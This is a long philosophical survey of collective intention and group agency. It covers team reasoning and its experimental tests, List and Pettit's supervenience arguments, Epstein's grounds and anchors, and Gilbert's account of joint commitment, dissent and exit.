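Gold and Sugden also use team reasoning to explain collective intentions. They think an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it, and that Tuomela and Miller, Searle and Bratman were all wrong to look instead for something special in the intention itself. Suppose two people want the same resource, and by custom one takes all of it while the other backs down to avoid a fight. Each intends to do their part because of what the other intends, and both know it. Gold and Sugden argue that this meets the core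 of Bratman's conditions, although one person is merely giving way.

Bratman can point to the willingness to help and adjust in his account, but Gold and Sugden object, as they did to Tuomela and Miller, that this relies on an intuitive idea of cooperation. On their own proposal, the person who backs down has no collective intention because she asked what was best for *her*, given what the other person would do.

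This gives Tuomela an answer to Seumas Miller's question about how the we-mode differs from the I-mode, since people in the two modes could have the same intention but reach it by different reasoning. But an observer couldn't tell the modes apart in Hi-Lo, because people in both can choose High.

### Wanting the best for the group is not enough

Hakli, Miller and Tuomela argue in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning* (2010) that the we-mode can't be reduced to the I-mode, drawing on mathematical results by the economist Michael Bacharach. The most promising reduction appeals to the pro-group I-mode. If each player in Hi-Lo cares only about the total that the pair receives, the outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 0 to each player instead of 2, 1 and 0, but the game is still Hi-Lo. Each player should choose High if she expects the other to choose High, and Low if she expects the other to choose Low. A we-mode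 reasoner instead compares combinations of choices, and the only best combination is for both to choose High. People who want exactly the same outcomes can therefore reach different conclusions about what to do, depending on which mode they reason in.

Gold and Sugden find that other unselfish motives don't give players a reason to avoid Low either. Players who dislike inequality have no reason to avoid it, because both always get the same amount. The same is true of players who like to repay kindness, because when both choose Low, each is doing as much for the other as she can, given the other's choice.

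The same problem appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players can cooperate or defect:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 2 each | You get -3, the other gets 3 |
| You defect | You get 3, the other gets -3 | 1 each |

A player who cares only about her own payoff should defect whatever the other does. Now suppose both players care only about their average payoff. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 to each of them, mutual defection 1, and anything else 0, which is the Hi-Lo game above. The players are no longer tempted to defect, but they still can't work out that they should cooperate unless they reason as a team.

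This is a strong argument that unselfish *preferences* can't replace the we-mode, but it may not rule out other facts about individuals. For example, a private person might follow the rule "choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone" and expect others to follow it too. Hakli and colleagues could reply that this is team reasoning, since the rule begins by ranking combinations. But individuals would still be the ones following the rule, so Hi-Lo gives no reason to believe in a group mind. And if the players could talk, they could agree to choose High.

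### Bacharach's model

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma can't be rational. If the payoffs capture what the players want, each does better by defecting, and someone who rationally cooperates must be playing a different game. Gold and Sugden accept this for players who think of themselves as separate agents. But they say the payoffs represent what each player wants as an individual, and that she may want something else as a member of the pair.

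Bacharach thought that people don't choose whether to see a situation as a problem "for me" or "for us", and compared this to seeing a drawing as either a duck or a rabbit. In Hi-Lo, where the players' interests coincide, they will normally see a problem "for us". In a Prisoner's Dilemma, one player may notice that both would gain by cooperating, while another notices that her partner could double-cross her.

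A team reasoner in a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore can't be sure that the other player is one too. In Bacharach's model, each player team-reasons with probability *w*, independently of the other, and anyone who doesn't team-reason defects. Team reasoners know *w* and look for the plan that would be best for the group if every team reasoner followed it. Suppose that the plan is to cooperate, and that the group's payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs:

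- Both players team-reason with probability *w*², and the group gets 2.
- Only one does with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and the group gets 0.
- Neither does with probability (1 − *w*)², and the group gets 1.

The plan to cooperate has an expected payoff of 2*w*² + (1 − *w*)², which equals 3*w*² − 2*w* + 1. The plan to defect gives the group 1 for certain, so the plan to cooperate is better when 3*w*² − 2*w* is greater than 0, which is when *w* is greater than 2/3. A plan on which only one of them cooperates yields 1 − *w*, so it is always worse than defecting.

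| Chance that each player team-reasons | Group's expected payoff from the plan to cooperate | Best plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | Defect |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | Defect |
| 2/3 | 1.00 | Either |
| 4/5 | 1.32 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 2.00 | Cooperate |

Even people who care only about the group should sometimes defect, because the risk of harm from cooperating alone may outweigh the possible benefit of cooperating together.

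When people play a Prisoner's Dilemma once for money with an anonymous partner, typically 40 to 50 per cent cooperate. According to Bacharach, this is because some players see the game as "ours" and others don't. This might also explain why cooperating seems obviously right to some people and defecting seems obviously right to others. But with the payoffs above, if everyone knows *w*, the model implies that either nobody cooperates or at least two thirds do. A rate of 45 per cent would fit only games in which cooperating alone does less damage to the group. Experimenters could test this by varying the payoffs.

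Gilbert treats an invitation such as "Would you like to dance?" as a step towards a joint commitment. Bacharach's view suggests that it instead helps the other person see the situation as one for "us". If he is right, two people can become a team without owing each other anything.

### Sugden's requirement of assurance

Suppose we change the Prisoner's Dilemma so that a lone cooperator gets 0 instead of -3. The average payoff when only one player cooperates is now 1.5, more than the 1 each gets if both defect. The plan to cooperate yields 1 + *w*, so in Bacharach's model a team reasoner should cooperate however unlikely it is that her partner will. She may get nothing while he takes 3, which many people would see more as exploitation than as teamwork.

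Sugden's version avoids this result. His team reasoner does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others also identify with the group, accept its objective and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough other countries have ratified it. This assurance could come from public promises or just from experience. For example, people who regularly see strangers give each other directions might come to think of this as a shared practice and give directions themselves.

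Sugden also came to think of team reasoning as a search for mutual benefit. On this view, a plan that raises the average benefit but leaves one member worse off isn't good enough. In *Voluntary interaction and the principle of mutual benefit* (2023), the economist Andrea Isoni and colleagues describe a related norm, that people who enter an interaction voluntarily should behave as people commonly expect in it, and report experimental evidence that people follow it. The norm applies more clearly to a customer who chooses to enter a shop than to a citizen who never chose her country.

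An individual reasoner in Hi-Lo needs to know what the other player will do. Sugden's team reasoner needs assurance only that her partner is also a team reasoner, and can then work out that her partner will choose High. But if this assurance comes only from experience of how people behave, an individual reasoner could use similar experience to predict that her partner will choose High. Sugden's version fits ordinary ideas about teamwork better than Bacharach's, but it weakens the argument that only team reasoning can explain success in Hi-Lo.

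### Testing team reasoning against its rivals

Ordinary Hi-Lo games are a poor test of team reasoning because several other theories also predict that people will choose High. In cognitive hierarchy theory, each player assumes that others reason slightly less far than she does, and the least sophisticated players choose at random. In strong Stackelberg reasoning, a player chooses as if her partner will foresee her choice and make the best reply to it. On that assumption, she gets 2 by choosing High and 1 by choosing Low.

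Experimenters test team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory by offering two players the same four cards, worth 10, 10, 10 and 9 points. The players score only if they choose the same card, and they cannot tell the 10s apart. If both pick a 10, they have a one in three chance of matching, so each can expect 3.3 points, whereas each gets 9 if both pick the 9. Team reasoners should therefore pick the 9. Someone who expects her partner to choose at random will pick a 10, because every card is equally likely to match and the 10s are worth more.

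Such experiments have given mixed results, so Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, tested the further prediction that people who identify more with their partner will make more of the choices that team reasoning recommends. They measured identification by asking players to choose the picture of two overlapping circles that showed how close they felt to their partner.

Their first experiment involved 632 students online. Some read a passage full of words such as "we" and "our", learned that they shared their partner's nationality and political preference, and entered a joint lottery that could triple their winnings. This did not make them feel detectably closer to their partner. They made an average of 4.82 team-reasoning choices out of ten, compared with 4.94 in the other group. But across both groups, people who felt closer to their partner made slightly more of these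 choices (correlation 0.18).

In the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory in pairs of friends, and each played with either their friend or a stranger. Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did, but both groups made roughly ten team-reasoning choices out of twenty. Closeness correlated with team-reasoning choices at 0.25 among strangers but only 0.07 among friends. When Thom and colleagues later sorted players by their overall pattern of choices, 46 per cent of strangers but only 21 per cent of friends fell into the team-reasoning group. Friends seem to have tried to predict each other instead, but they matched on no more cards than strangers did, averaging 4.6 out of twenty compared with 5.2.

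A correlation of 0.18 means that closeness accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in choices, and the experiments don't show that feeling closer causes team reasoning. The result for friends is also a problem for the view that close relationships make people reason as a team. Still, cognitive hierarchy theory has no obvious explanation for the link among strangers, even if it could predict the same card choices with different assumptions about unsophisticated players. The link also can't simply reflect a belief that similar people choose alike, because the students who learned what they had in common judged their partners more similar but didn't choose differently.

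Other experiments have tried to make a common goal more obvious. Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues (2018), in *Team reasoning*, used the centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop. The amount to share grows as they continue, but whoever stops gets the larger part. A player reasoning individually would stop on the last turn, so her partner should stop on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn. People cooperated more when the experimenters described the players as two footballers trying to score. The researchers found something similar in a beer garden during the 2014 World Cup. Team reasoning would predict this, though the football story may also have changed what players expected from each other.

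In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) found that most people preferred team-reasoning choices both in lifelike stories and in abstract games with a suitable structure. But *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* cites evidence that players often consider two or more kinds of reasoning before deciding. If so, it may be a mistake to look for one explanation of everyone's choices.

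In most of these games, the players want the same outcome or can easily see one that suits them both. Isoni and Sugden (2025) used games with more conflict in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*. Each of 100 people played 24 one-shot games. In each game, two players separately claimed parts of a prize without communicating, and the layout gave them spatial cues. Isoni and Sugden tested team reasoning against models of limited best-reply reasoning and present their findings as new evidence for team reasoning. Bargaining is more like most collective decisions than Hi-Lo is, because the players must also settle who gets what.

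### What is best for us?

If people can want different things as private persons and as group members, the result of a vote may depend on which preferences they express. Suppose three villagers have a grant that will pay either to resurface one street or to repair the village hall. Each lives on a different street and privately ranks her own street first and the hall second. If they vote for their private first choices, each street gets one vote and the hall gets none. But if they ask "What is best for us?", all three may vote for the hall.

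An outsider who saw only the ballots couldn't tell which question the villagers had answered. Printing "What is best for the village?" at the top wouldn't be enough, because someone might still vote for her own street, or sincerely believe that it was what the village needed most. The card games don't show how often people's rankings would change in this way, since the players were trying to match each other, not to decide anything for a group.

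Team reasoning also needs a group objective, and the theory doesn't supply one. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) points out that any outcome that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off is best under some group objective. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the objective counts the first player's payoff ten times as heavily as the second's. Mutual cooperation then scores 22, but the outcome where only the first player defects scores 27, so team reasoners with this objective would exploit the second player. Gold and Sugden avoid this by assuming that the objective treats both players alike, which is a reasonable but extra assumption about fairness.

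Hi-Lo hides the problem because both players rank the outcomes in the same way. The villagers may not, even if each of them sincerely tries to judge what is best for the village. Suppose that they are now choosing between the hall, new drains and a bus service:

| Villager | Best for the village | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Hall | Drains | Bus |
| B | Drains | Bus | Hall |
| C | Bus | Hall | Drains |

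Suppose three villagers, each thinking as a group member, must choose between the hall, the drains and the bus. Two prefer the hall to the drains, two prefer the drains to the bus, and two prefer the bus to the hall, so whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. They can't answer "What should we do?" until they have a way to combine their rankings. As with List and Pettit's theorem about judgments, the problem doesn't depend on anyone being selfish or irrational.

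*The Paradox of Social Interaction* (2022) discusses virtual bargaining, an alternative that doesn't need a group objective. People ask what they would agree to if they could negotiate, rather than what a single collective agent would want. This works well in Hi-Lo, where anyone would agree to choose High. But in a real negotiation, the terms usually depend on what happens if the talks fail. If villager C minded least about losing the grant, she could hold out for the bus, and an imagined negotiation that allowed for this would favour her too.

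## Whether group attitudes depend only on members' attitudes

The three villagers' choice depends on the order in which they compare the options. If they vote between the hall and the drains first, then put the winner against the bus service, they choose the bus. If they start with the drains and the bus, they choose the hall. No villager's ranking has changed, so something besides the rankings must help determine what the village wants.

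Group attitudes supervene on members' attitudes if group attitudes cannot differ unless members' attitudes also differ. In *Ontology, methodological individualism, and the foundations of the social sciences*, Sugden (2015) illustrates supervenience with a slope of loose rock at the foot of a mountain. The slope cannot get steeper unless some rocks move, although no single rock has a gradient. Likewise, a group's attitude could supervene on its members' attitudes without resembling any of them.

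### One question at a time or all at once

In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit distinguish two versions of the idea that a group's attitudes depend only on its members' attitudes. On the proposition-wise version, members' judgments about a claim determine the group's judgment about that claim. On the set-wise version, members' judgments about all the claims, taken together, determine all of the group's judgments.

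Suppose the three travellers from the airport example make two trips to Chicago and use the premise-based procedure for both. They still think they should take the train if and only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough.

| Question | Travellers who say yes on the first trip | Travellers who say yes on the second trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it safe enough? | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Is it quick enough? | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
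| Is it scenic enough? | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Should we take it? | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **Group's decision** | **Take the train** | **Don't take it** |

On both trips, every traveller thinks the group should not take the train. On the first trip, each traveller rejects a different reason for taking it, so a majority accepts each reason and the group decides to take the train. On the second trip, every traveller rejects every reason, and the group decides not to take it. The group's view about taking the train differs between the trips even though the members' views about it are the same, so proposition-wise supervenience fails.

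The same thing would happen in any group that followed the majority on each reason and kept its views consistent. It would not happen in a group that let one member decide everything, or that accepted only what every member accepts. List and Pettit therefore claim only that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot *generally* be determined by its members' judgments on that proposition.

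The example is consistent with set-wise supervenience because the travellers' views about safety, speed and scenery differ between the trips. If we know that the group uses the premise-based procedure and which questions it treats as premises, we can calculate all its judgments from a full list of its members' judgments. This is why List and Pettit think there is nothing mysterious about a group holding a view its members reject.

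In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) denies that such results show group agency to be irreducible to individual agency. He argues that List and Pettit rely on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes must determine a group's intention. Someone could reject their conclusion, for example, by denying that the output of the premise-based procedure is an intention of the group. The two trips show that this output can differ from what the travellers think about the train, but they leave open whether it counts as a group intention.

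What members contribute can also differ from what they think. In a passage that Sugden quotes from their 2011 book, List and Pettit say that a group's attitudes are determined "in one way or another, by certain contributions of its members". A traveller who thinks the train is safe but votes that it isn't can change the group's decision without changing her mind about the train. We could restore supervenience by adding her intention to mislead the others to the list of attitudes, but the list would then have to cover how members mean to vote as well as what they believe.

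A reply in the same journal issue, *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), gives empirical reasons for doubting that even set-wise supervenience is necessary. ("Doxastic" means concerned with belief.) Group agency may be unmysterious whether or not supervenience holds, as long as the group's rationality and some of its members' dispositions to behave affect each other systematically. Pettit's worker-owners could be an example. The chairperson announces what the company intends, the workers adjust their own intentions, and what they do next affects the company's later decisions.

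### Where the procedure comes from

Set-wise supervenience takes the procedure as given. The travellers' procedure seems to depend on their current attitudes. They vote on the reasons because each is willing to, and if they all preferred to vote directly on whether to take the train, they would be using a different procedure. We can therefore add their attitudes towards the procedure to the list, and the group's view still cannot change unless something on the list does.

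It is harder to explain the decisions of Pettit's political party by its members' current attitudes alone, because its votes in March and June limit what it can decide in September. A second party could have members with exactly the same opinions now, but have voted in March to raise taxes. If both parties stand by their earlier decisions, they will reach different budgets in September. The difference comes from the attitudes members had in March, and some of those members may have left.

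A defender of supervenience could reply that old votes count only because the present members treat them as binding. That may be true, but members can be willing to follow minutes they don't remember. The members of both parties could be equally willing to do this and still be committed to different things, because their minutes differ. So present attitudes may explain why a record has authority, but they do not determine its content.

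In other groups, the procedure comes from law or from outsiders. Sugden explains that a legislature's decisions depend on rules for combining votes that the legislature typically did not make, and that an electorate chooses the legislature's members. The philosopher Brian Epstein points out in *The Ant Trap* that the nine justices of the United States Supreme Court do not determine the court's powers, membership or existence.

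Sugden agrees with Epstein about legislatures but doubts that social scientists needed to hear it. Since James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's work in 1962, economists who study voting have treated the rules as something people can design. Sugden also thinks it is too vague to ask whether all social facts supervene on all facts about individuals. If a model defines a society's preference as the result of majority votes between pairs of options, that preference supervenes, within the model, on how individuals vote. In the real world, the answer depends on what we count as a fact about an individual. This is a fair complaint about the general thesis, but we can still ask whether a particular group's decision could have been different if its members' attitudes had been the same.

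### When a vote doesn't count

Epstein's argument about groups gives a reason to think that group attitudes do not depend only on members' attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a body that can take some action only if a sergeant at arms, who is not a member, has convened a meeting. Suppose the members gather on Monday and Tuesday, believe on both days that the sergeant has convened them, and vote the same way for the same reasons. If he convened only Monday's meeting, the body acted only on Monday, although nothing in its members' minds was different.

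Levine explains in *Is social science too anthropocentric?* that, on Epstein's view, the date also helps determine whether the Supreme Court is in session.

A real case of this kind arose in a dispute about an English working men's club. The members had met and elected officers, and the first judge held that the meeting was valid even though the club had not followed its own rules. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to New Law Journal's report of *Speechley and others v Allott and others* (2014), the rules required a ballot, and the court held that electing people by acclaim or a show of hands was a failure of substance, not just form. The club had also not given adequate notice of the business. It had therefore not validly elected its president or treasurer. Counsel's summary of the case adds that the business the members thought they had done at the meeting had no effect.

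The ballot rule may have been meant to reveal what members really wanted, since people sometimes vote differently when their neighbours can see. But the ruling did not depend on showing that anyone had done so. Another club whose members held the same opinions and raised their hands for the same people would have had a new president if its rules had allowed a show of hands and it had given proper notice.

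A distinction that Epstein explains in *Replies to Hawley, Mikkola, and Hindriks* (2018) suggests that it would not be enough for List and Pettit to treat the rules about notice as part of the procedure, which they hold fixed anyway. Epstein separates the *grounds* of a social fact, which are the facts that make it up, from its *anchors*, which set the conditions that the grounds have to meet. For example, one ground for a piece of paper's being a dollar bill is that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing printed it. The anchors are whatever made this a condition for being a dollar bill.

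Epstein distinguishes grounds from anchors because the conditions for belonging to a category can apply where its anchors don't exist. In his view, ordering a massacre at Nishapur made Genghis Khan a war criminal, although the treaties and trials that anchor the category came centuries later. Epstein thinks this would be true even if the world had ended in 1500, before any of those treaties or trials.

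The facts that gave the club its rule book are anchors, while the grounds of its decision include both the members' votes and the fact that somebody gave notice. Two clubs with the same rule book and the same votes will have decided different things if only one of them gave notice. So even when the procedure is held fixed, members' contributions are not the only thing that can vary. The philosophers Hawley and Mikkola object that anchors are just more grounds. If they are right, the adoption of the rule book is also among the grounds, and even more of what fixes the club's decision lies outside its present members' minds.

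### Outside the membership or outside people altogether?

The sergeant at arms and whoever failed to post the club's notice are both people, so these examples show that people outside a group, or things its members do unintentionally, can help determine its decisions. Epstein also wants to refute ontological individualism, the view that facts about individuals and their interactions fix all social facts. *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (Epstein, 2007) argues that these facts are not enough, even if we include people's local environments and practices.

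Guala (2022), in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, describes two of Epstein's best-known examples. George W. Bush's victory in the 2000 presidential election depended on the count in Florida, and therefore on partly punched ballot cards that the tabulating machines did not count. Starbucks could become insolvent overnight if a power surge broke its refrigerators and spoiled its milk while all its owners, employees and accountants were asleep.

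The Starbucks example has little to do with collective attitudes, because insolvency is not an attitude. The company would presumably keep believing it was solvent until someone checked the refrigerators. The election is more relevant, since the voters' preferences were the same regardless of how the machines read the cards.

One reply is to let individualism include material things as well as people, since individualists originally worried about group minds and similar entities, not about ballot cards. Guala has some sympathy with this reply but thinks another is better. He argues that individualists need to defend their view only for the properties that social scientists use to explain and predict, and that many of the facts in Epstein's examples are not of this kind. *Ontological Individualism Defended* (2026) also offers two responses to the challenge from physical factors.

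Guala's reply has some force for the club. To predict whether members would obey the new president, we would do better to ask whether they believed they had elected one than to check the rules about notice. The election's invalidity would matter only when someone raised it, as the claimant did. But a bank deciding whose signature to accept on the club's cheques would need to know who the officers actually were, and the members' beliefs would be evidence of this without settling it.

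### How the four accounts differ

Of the four accounts, Bratman's gives the largest role to what members think now. Whether you and I share an intention to cook dinner depends on our intentions about dinner and on what we know about each other's intentions. If either of us gives up the plan, Bratman's conditions no longer hold. We can also tell whether we meet them without knowing our views on other questions, so the account is close to proposition-wise supervenience.

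Tuomela's account is similar for small groups, because a joint intention consists of the members' we-intentions. It is less clear whether a political party's attitudes depend only on its members' attitudes. Nadia can be ready to follow her party's plan without knowing what it is, and volunteers in another party could be just as ready to follow a different plan. Tuomela would say that each party's attitudes depend on what people have accepted for it, some of them perhaps years ago.

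On Gilbert's account, even two people can share an intention to do something that neither now personally intends to do. If Ned and Olive are jointly committed to reaching the top of a hill, they still share that intention when each privately plans to go only halfway. Two strangers on the same path with the same private plans share no intention, because they have no joint commitment.

Ned and Olive remember their plan and the strangers have none to remember, so the two pairs do not have exactly the same attitudes. But memory probably doesn't keep the commitment in force. Smith compared joint commitment to a promise, which can still bind people who have forgotten making it. If the comparison is right, Ned and Olive's shared intention could outlast their personal intentions and even their memory of forming it. It would depend on what they once expressed to each other and on whether they have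 cancelled it since.

List and Pettit's group agents lie between these cases. Members' present opinions affect the group's attitudes, but only through a procedure and a record that may be older than any member.

### What a survey of the members can reveal

Suppose a pollster asks the three travellers only whether they should take the train, and predicts that the group will do what most of them say. Each traveller can have any of eight combinations of views about safety, speed and scenery, so there are 512 combinations for the three of them. The pollster would be right in 470 of these, or 92 per cent of the time if all are equally likely. But the premise-based procedure leads the group to take the train in only 64 combinations, and in 42 of those, about two thirds, the pollster would wrongly predict that it won't, because most travellers think it shouldn't.

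Real opinions are less evenly spread, and the survey would be more accurate if the travellers tended to agree. The pollster could solve the problem by also asking about their reasons, as long as she knew the procedure and the travellers voted as they had answered. To predict what the party will decide in September, she would also need its minutes. To find out whom the club had elected, she would need its rule book and some evidence that the meeting was valid, and she might not get either by asking the members what they think.

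Suppose a couple are asked about their plans for dinner. If both say that they intend to cook together and to make their plans fit, and each knows that the other intends the same, Bratman would have most of what he needs to say that they share an intention. Gilbert would also want to know what they had said to each other, and whether they had since called off the plan.

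## Dissent, exit and the cancelling of a joint commitment

If a couple have jointly committed themselves to cooking dinner, neither can cancel the commitment alone. Under Gilbert's concurrence condition, no party can change or cancel a shared intention, or free herself from it, without the agreement of all the others, unless the parties have some special background understanding.

Gilbert supports this with the story of Queenie and Rom, who intend to go shopping in a nearby town and have to walk several miles to get there in time. Halfway there, Queenie slows down. Rom asks her to hurry up, and she apologises. Later she stops and announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that, and he need only say "We're on our way to the shops!" to explain why. If Queenie had asked whether he minded her stopping, he would have reacted differently.

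Gilbert thinks that Rom's explanation is complete as it stands. A critic could reply that it seems complete only because Rom and Queenie both know the rest, including that Rom has walked for miles assuming Queenie was coming.

In a variant of the story, Queenie gets Rom to agree before they set out that she can stop whenever she likes. If she then stops, he has no complaint. Sometimes the nature of the activity makes it clear that a participant can stop at will. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along talking for as long as that suits them both. Patty can stop when she wants, but she might need Fred's agreement to stay with him all the way to Central Park.

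These exceptions make the condition hard to test, because Gilbert can explain any apparent freedom to leave by appealing to an unspoken understanding. The duet singers who told each other "no obligations" are an example.

### What an unwilling member can do

Suppose Queenie comes to think that the trip is a mistake. The table shows what Gilbert's account implies about four things she might do.

| What Queenie does | Is the commitment still in force? | Can Rom rebuke her? |
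| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps her opinion to herself and keeps walking | Yes | No |
| Says "Personally, I think this is a waste of an afternoon", and keeps walking | Yes | No, because she is speaking only for herself |
| Stops without asking | Usually, until Rom treats it as over | Yes |
| Asks Rom whether she can stop | Until he agrees | No, if she waits for his answer |

A member can voice dissent from a collective belief by saying what she "personally" thinks, but acting on that view may still be objectionable. In an example from Gilbert and Pilchman, a collective belief that smoking is bad also limits whether members can smoke. A member may say that she personally sees nothing wrong with smoking, but it would be objectionable for her to smoke.

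Getting permission may not end a disagreement. In *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, Roth (2004) describes two people painting a house. One insists on going to buy special brushes. The other knows that the brushes won't work and that the shop will be closed, but gives in, expecting his partner to learn from the mistake. The partner now has permission to go, but their plans for painting the house still conflict.

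Gilbert's view of what happens when someone breaks a joint commitment seems to have changed. Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, held that a break ends the commitment for everyone. Suppose Mike and Jane agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. If they had simply exchanged promises, Jane's promise would survive Mike's failure to turn up. Gilbert thinks that the obligations of an agreement stand or fall together, so Jane would no longer owe Mike anything. (She may still have to feed the dog, but for the dog's sake.)

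Andersen and Andersen report in *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments* that Gilbert later leaned toward the view that breaking a joint commitment usually allows the other parties to end it but doesn't end it automatically. She made an exception for pairs like Mike and Jane, in which each person has only one thing to do. The later view fits Queenie's case better, because Rom can tell her to get up and keep walking, which would make little sense if she had already ended the commitment by sitting down.

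### Being right to break a commitment

Gilbert thinks a person can be morally right to break a joint commitment that still binds her. If you agree to go to a party but miss it to save someone's life, you have done the right thing, but you have also broken your agreement.

Gilbert contrasts the obligation to go to the party with the case of Sally, who sees a child fall and break its arm. An elderly person then collapses nearby with a heart attack, and Sally should now help them first. Gilbert thinks that Sally's obligation to help the child immediately has disappeared, so she violates nothing by leaving the child for a while. The obligation to go to the party doesn't disappear in this way, because only the people who made the agreement can cancel it.

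The cases may not differ so much. The guest owes the host an explanation, but Sally might owe the child one too. We may say that the guest broke an agreement only because there was one to break, not because an obligation survived the emergency.

The same question arises when circumstances make a plan dangerous. In Andersen and Andersen's example, Alex, Brian and Corinne jointly commit to making lasagna at Brian's house that evening. A storm then makes the roads unsafe, and the authorities advise everyone to stay indoors. Alex and Corinne can obviously stay at home. One explanation is that the three committed themselves on the unspoken condition that it would be safe, so the storm ended the commitment.

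Andersen and Andersen reject this explanation. If Alex had lived in Brian's building, the two of them could still have made the lasagna, so the commitment would have survived and Corinne would have violated it by staying at home. Whether she violated it would depend on where Alex lived. They propose instead that she violates the commitment in both cases, but that Brian has a moral duty not to rebuke her. If neither guest comes, the commitment ends, since Brian has nobody left to cook with.

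They use this to answer philosophers who find the concurrence condition too strict. Cancelling a commitment requires everyone's agreement, but people can sometimes safely break one, and so end it, without asking anybody. This makes Gilbert's account less demanding in practice, but many critics would deny that Corinne has violated anything. A simpler explanation is that each of the three committed to come *if she or he safely could*. Corinne would then have done nothing wrong wherever Alex lived, and Gilbert could treat the condition as a background understanding.

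A storm is an easy case because nobody would blame Corinne, but on Gilbert's account, a member's own inclinations are not enough to justify breaking a joint commitment. Tossut, in *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment*, objects that if individual preferences are excluded in this way, a fair defection can never be rational. She argues that Gilbert's more recent attempt to bring them back in doesn't solve the problem.

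### Agreements at gunpoint

Philosophers usually hold that an agreement made under threat doesn't bind, and many say it isn't an agreement at all. They argue that a genuine agreement always creates a moral obligation, and that a coerced agreement creates none and so isn't genuine.

Gilbert thinks this confuses two kinds of obligation. Suppose Emily's father points a shotgun at Ben, who says that he agrees to marry her. Ben may have no moral obligation to go through with it, but he has still agreed, and he has the kind of obligation that comes with any agreement. Gilbert gives two reasons for thinking that he really agreed:

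- People naturally say "He forced me to agree", and not only "He forced me to pretend to agree".
- Making an agreement is a simple matter, and people normally know when they have made one. If coercion prevented agreement, they would first have to judge whether the pressure on them was bad enough to count as coercion.

She also distinguishes Ben from Betty, who signs a contract because a trickster tells her he wants her autograph. Betty never decided to sign a contract, whereas Ben did decide to agree, though he had a terrible reason to. His agreement may even affect what he does later, since the thought that he has agreed could settle the matter if he comes to like Emily but finds it hard to make up his mind.

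Gilbert accepts that such an obligation can count for very little. In another of her examples, an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still while he rampages through the house. Emily may have a moral duty to escape as soon as he leaves the room.

Gilbert's account has troubling implications about the intruder. If Emily owes it to him, in Gilbert's sense, to sit still, he has the standing to rebuke her for escaping, even if he would be wrong to use it. Gilbert also compares a joint commitment to a lock that opens only if every party turns a key. If the comparison holds here, Emily cannot get out of their agreement unless the intruder agrees to end it.

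Gilbert's appeal to ordinary language doesn't settle whether coerced agreements create obligations, because people also say "He forced me to agree, so I don't owe him anything." She takes the first half literally and reads the second half as being only about moral debts. Her arguments are good evidence that people can agree under threat, but weaker evidence that they owe the person threatening them anything.

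### Easier ways to leave

Leaving is much easier on Bratman's account, because a shared intention lasts only as long as the participants' own intentions do. Queenie ends it when she gives up her own intention, possibly a mile before she tells Rom. Any wrong she does him by stopping without warning is an ordinary moral wrong.

Gilbert turns this into an argument against Bratman. Anyone can cancel a personal intention by changing her mind, so if a shared intention consisted of personal intentions, one party could cancel it alone. Since Rom thinks Queenie can't do this, a shared intention must consist of something else. Bratman can answer that Rom's protest is about how Queenie ought to treat him, not about whether they still share an intention.

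Roth takes a position between these two. He agrees with Gilbert that people who act together have special commitments to each other, but he thinks that a participant can sometimes revise or leave the shared activity without asking. He describes a range of possible rules, from one where a change of mind is enough to one where everyone must consent. In between, a participant is entitled to change or leave the plan by default, but the others can challenge her.

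Suppose you know a lot about modern art, so I let you make the decisions for our day at the Museum of Modern Art. We arrive to find it very crowded. Roth thinks you should be able to change the whole plan if you go about it reasonably, even though I put you in charge of only the museum visit. We could not have listed in advance every change that might turn out to be sensible.

Rom's protest fits Roth's view as well as Gilbert's, since he could be challenging Queenie's decision rather than reminding her that she needed his permission. The two views differ more clearly if Queenie has a good reason to stop. If she learns that the shops have closed early, and Rom is too far ahead to hear her, Roth would probably say that she can turn back and explain later. Gilbert would say either that she is breaking the commitment, perhaps justifiably, or that they had an understanding about such cases. Surveys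 can test whether people expect the person leaving to ask permission or only to give notice, but they would also have to vary the reason for leaving.

Roth's rule doesn't always determine whether the plan is still on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the others have to accept a change unless they think it is a mistake. If Rom thinks Queenie is mistaken about the shops, they still have to settle who is right.

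### Leaving a group that has rules

Unanimity becomes impractical as a group grows, because each new member could block a cancellation. Suppose each of the 20 members of a walking club is 95 per cent likely to agree to cancel a trip, and they decide independently. The chance that all 20 agree is about 36 per cent.

Clubs avoid this by adopting rules. On Gilbert's account, the members can jointly commit themselves to accept the result of a majority vote. A majority can then cancel the trip, and a member who voted to keep it has no grounds for complaint. The rules might also let members resign by letter, which would free them from the club's plans without cancelling those plans.

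Gilbert's account implies that members who are jointly committed to following a set of rules can change them only if everyone agrees, unless the rules include a procedure for changing them. List and Pettit's account has no such default, because who can change the rules and whether a member can leave depend on how the group is organised.

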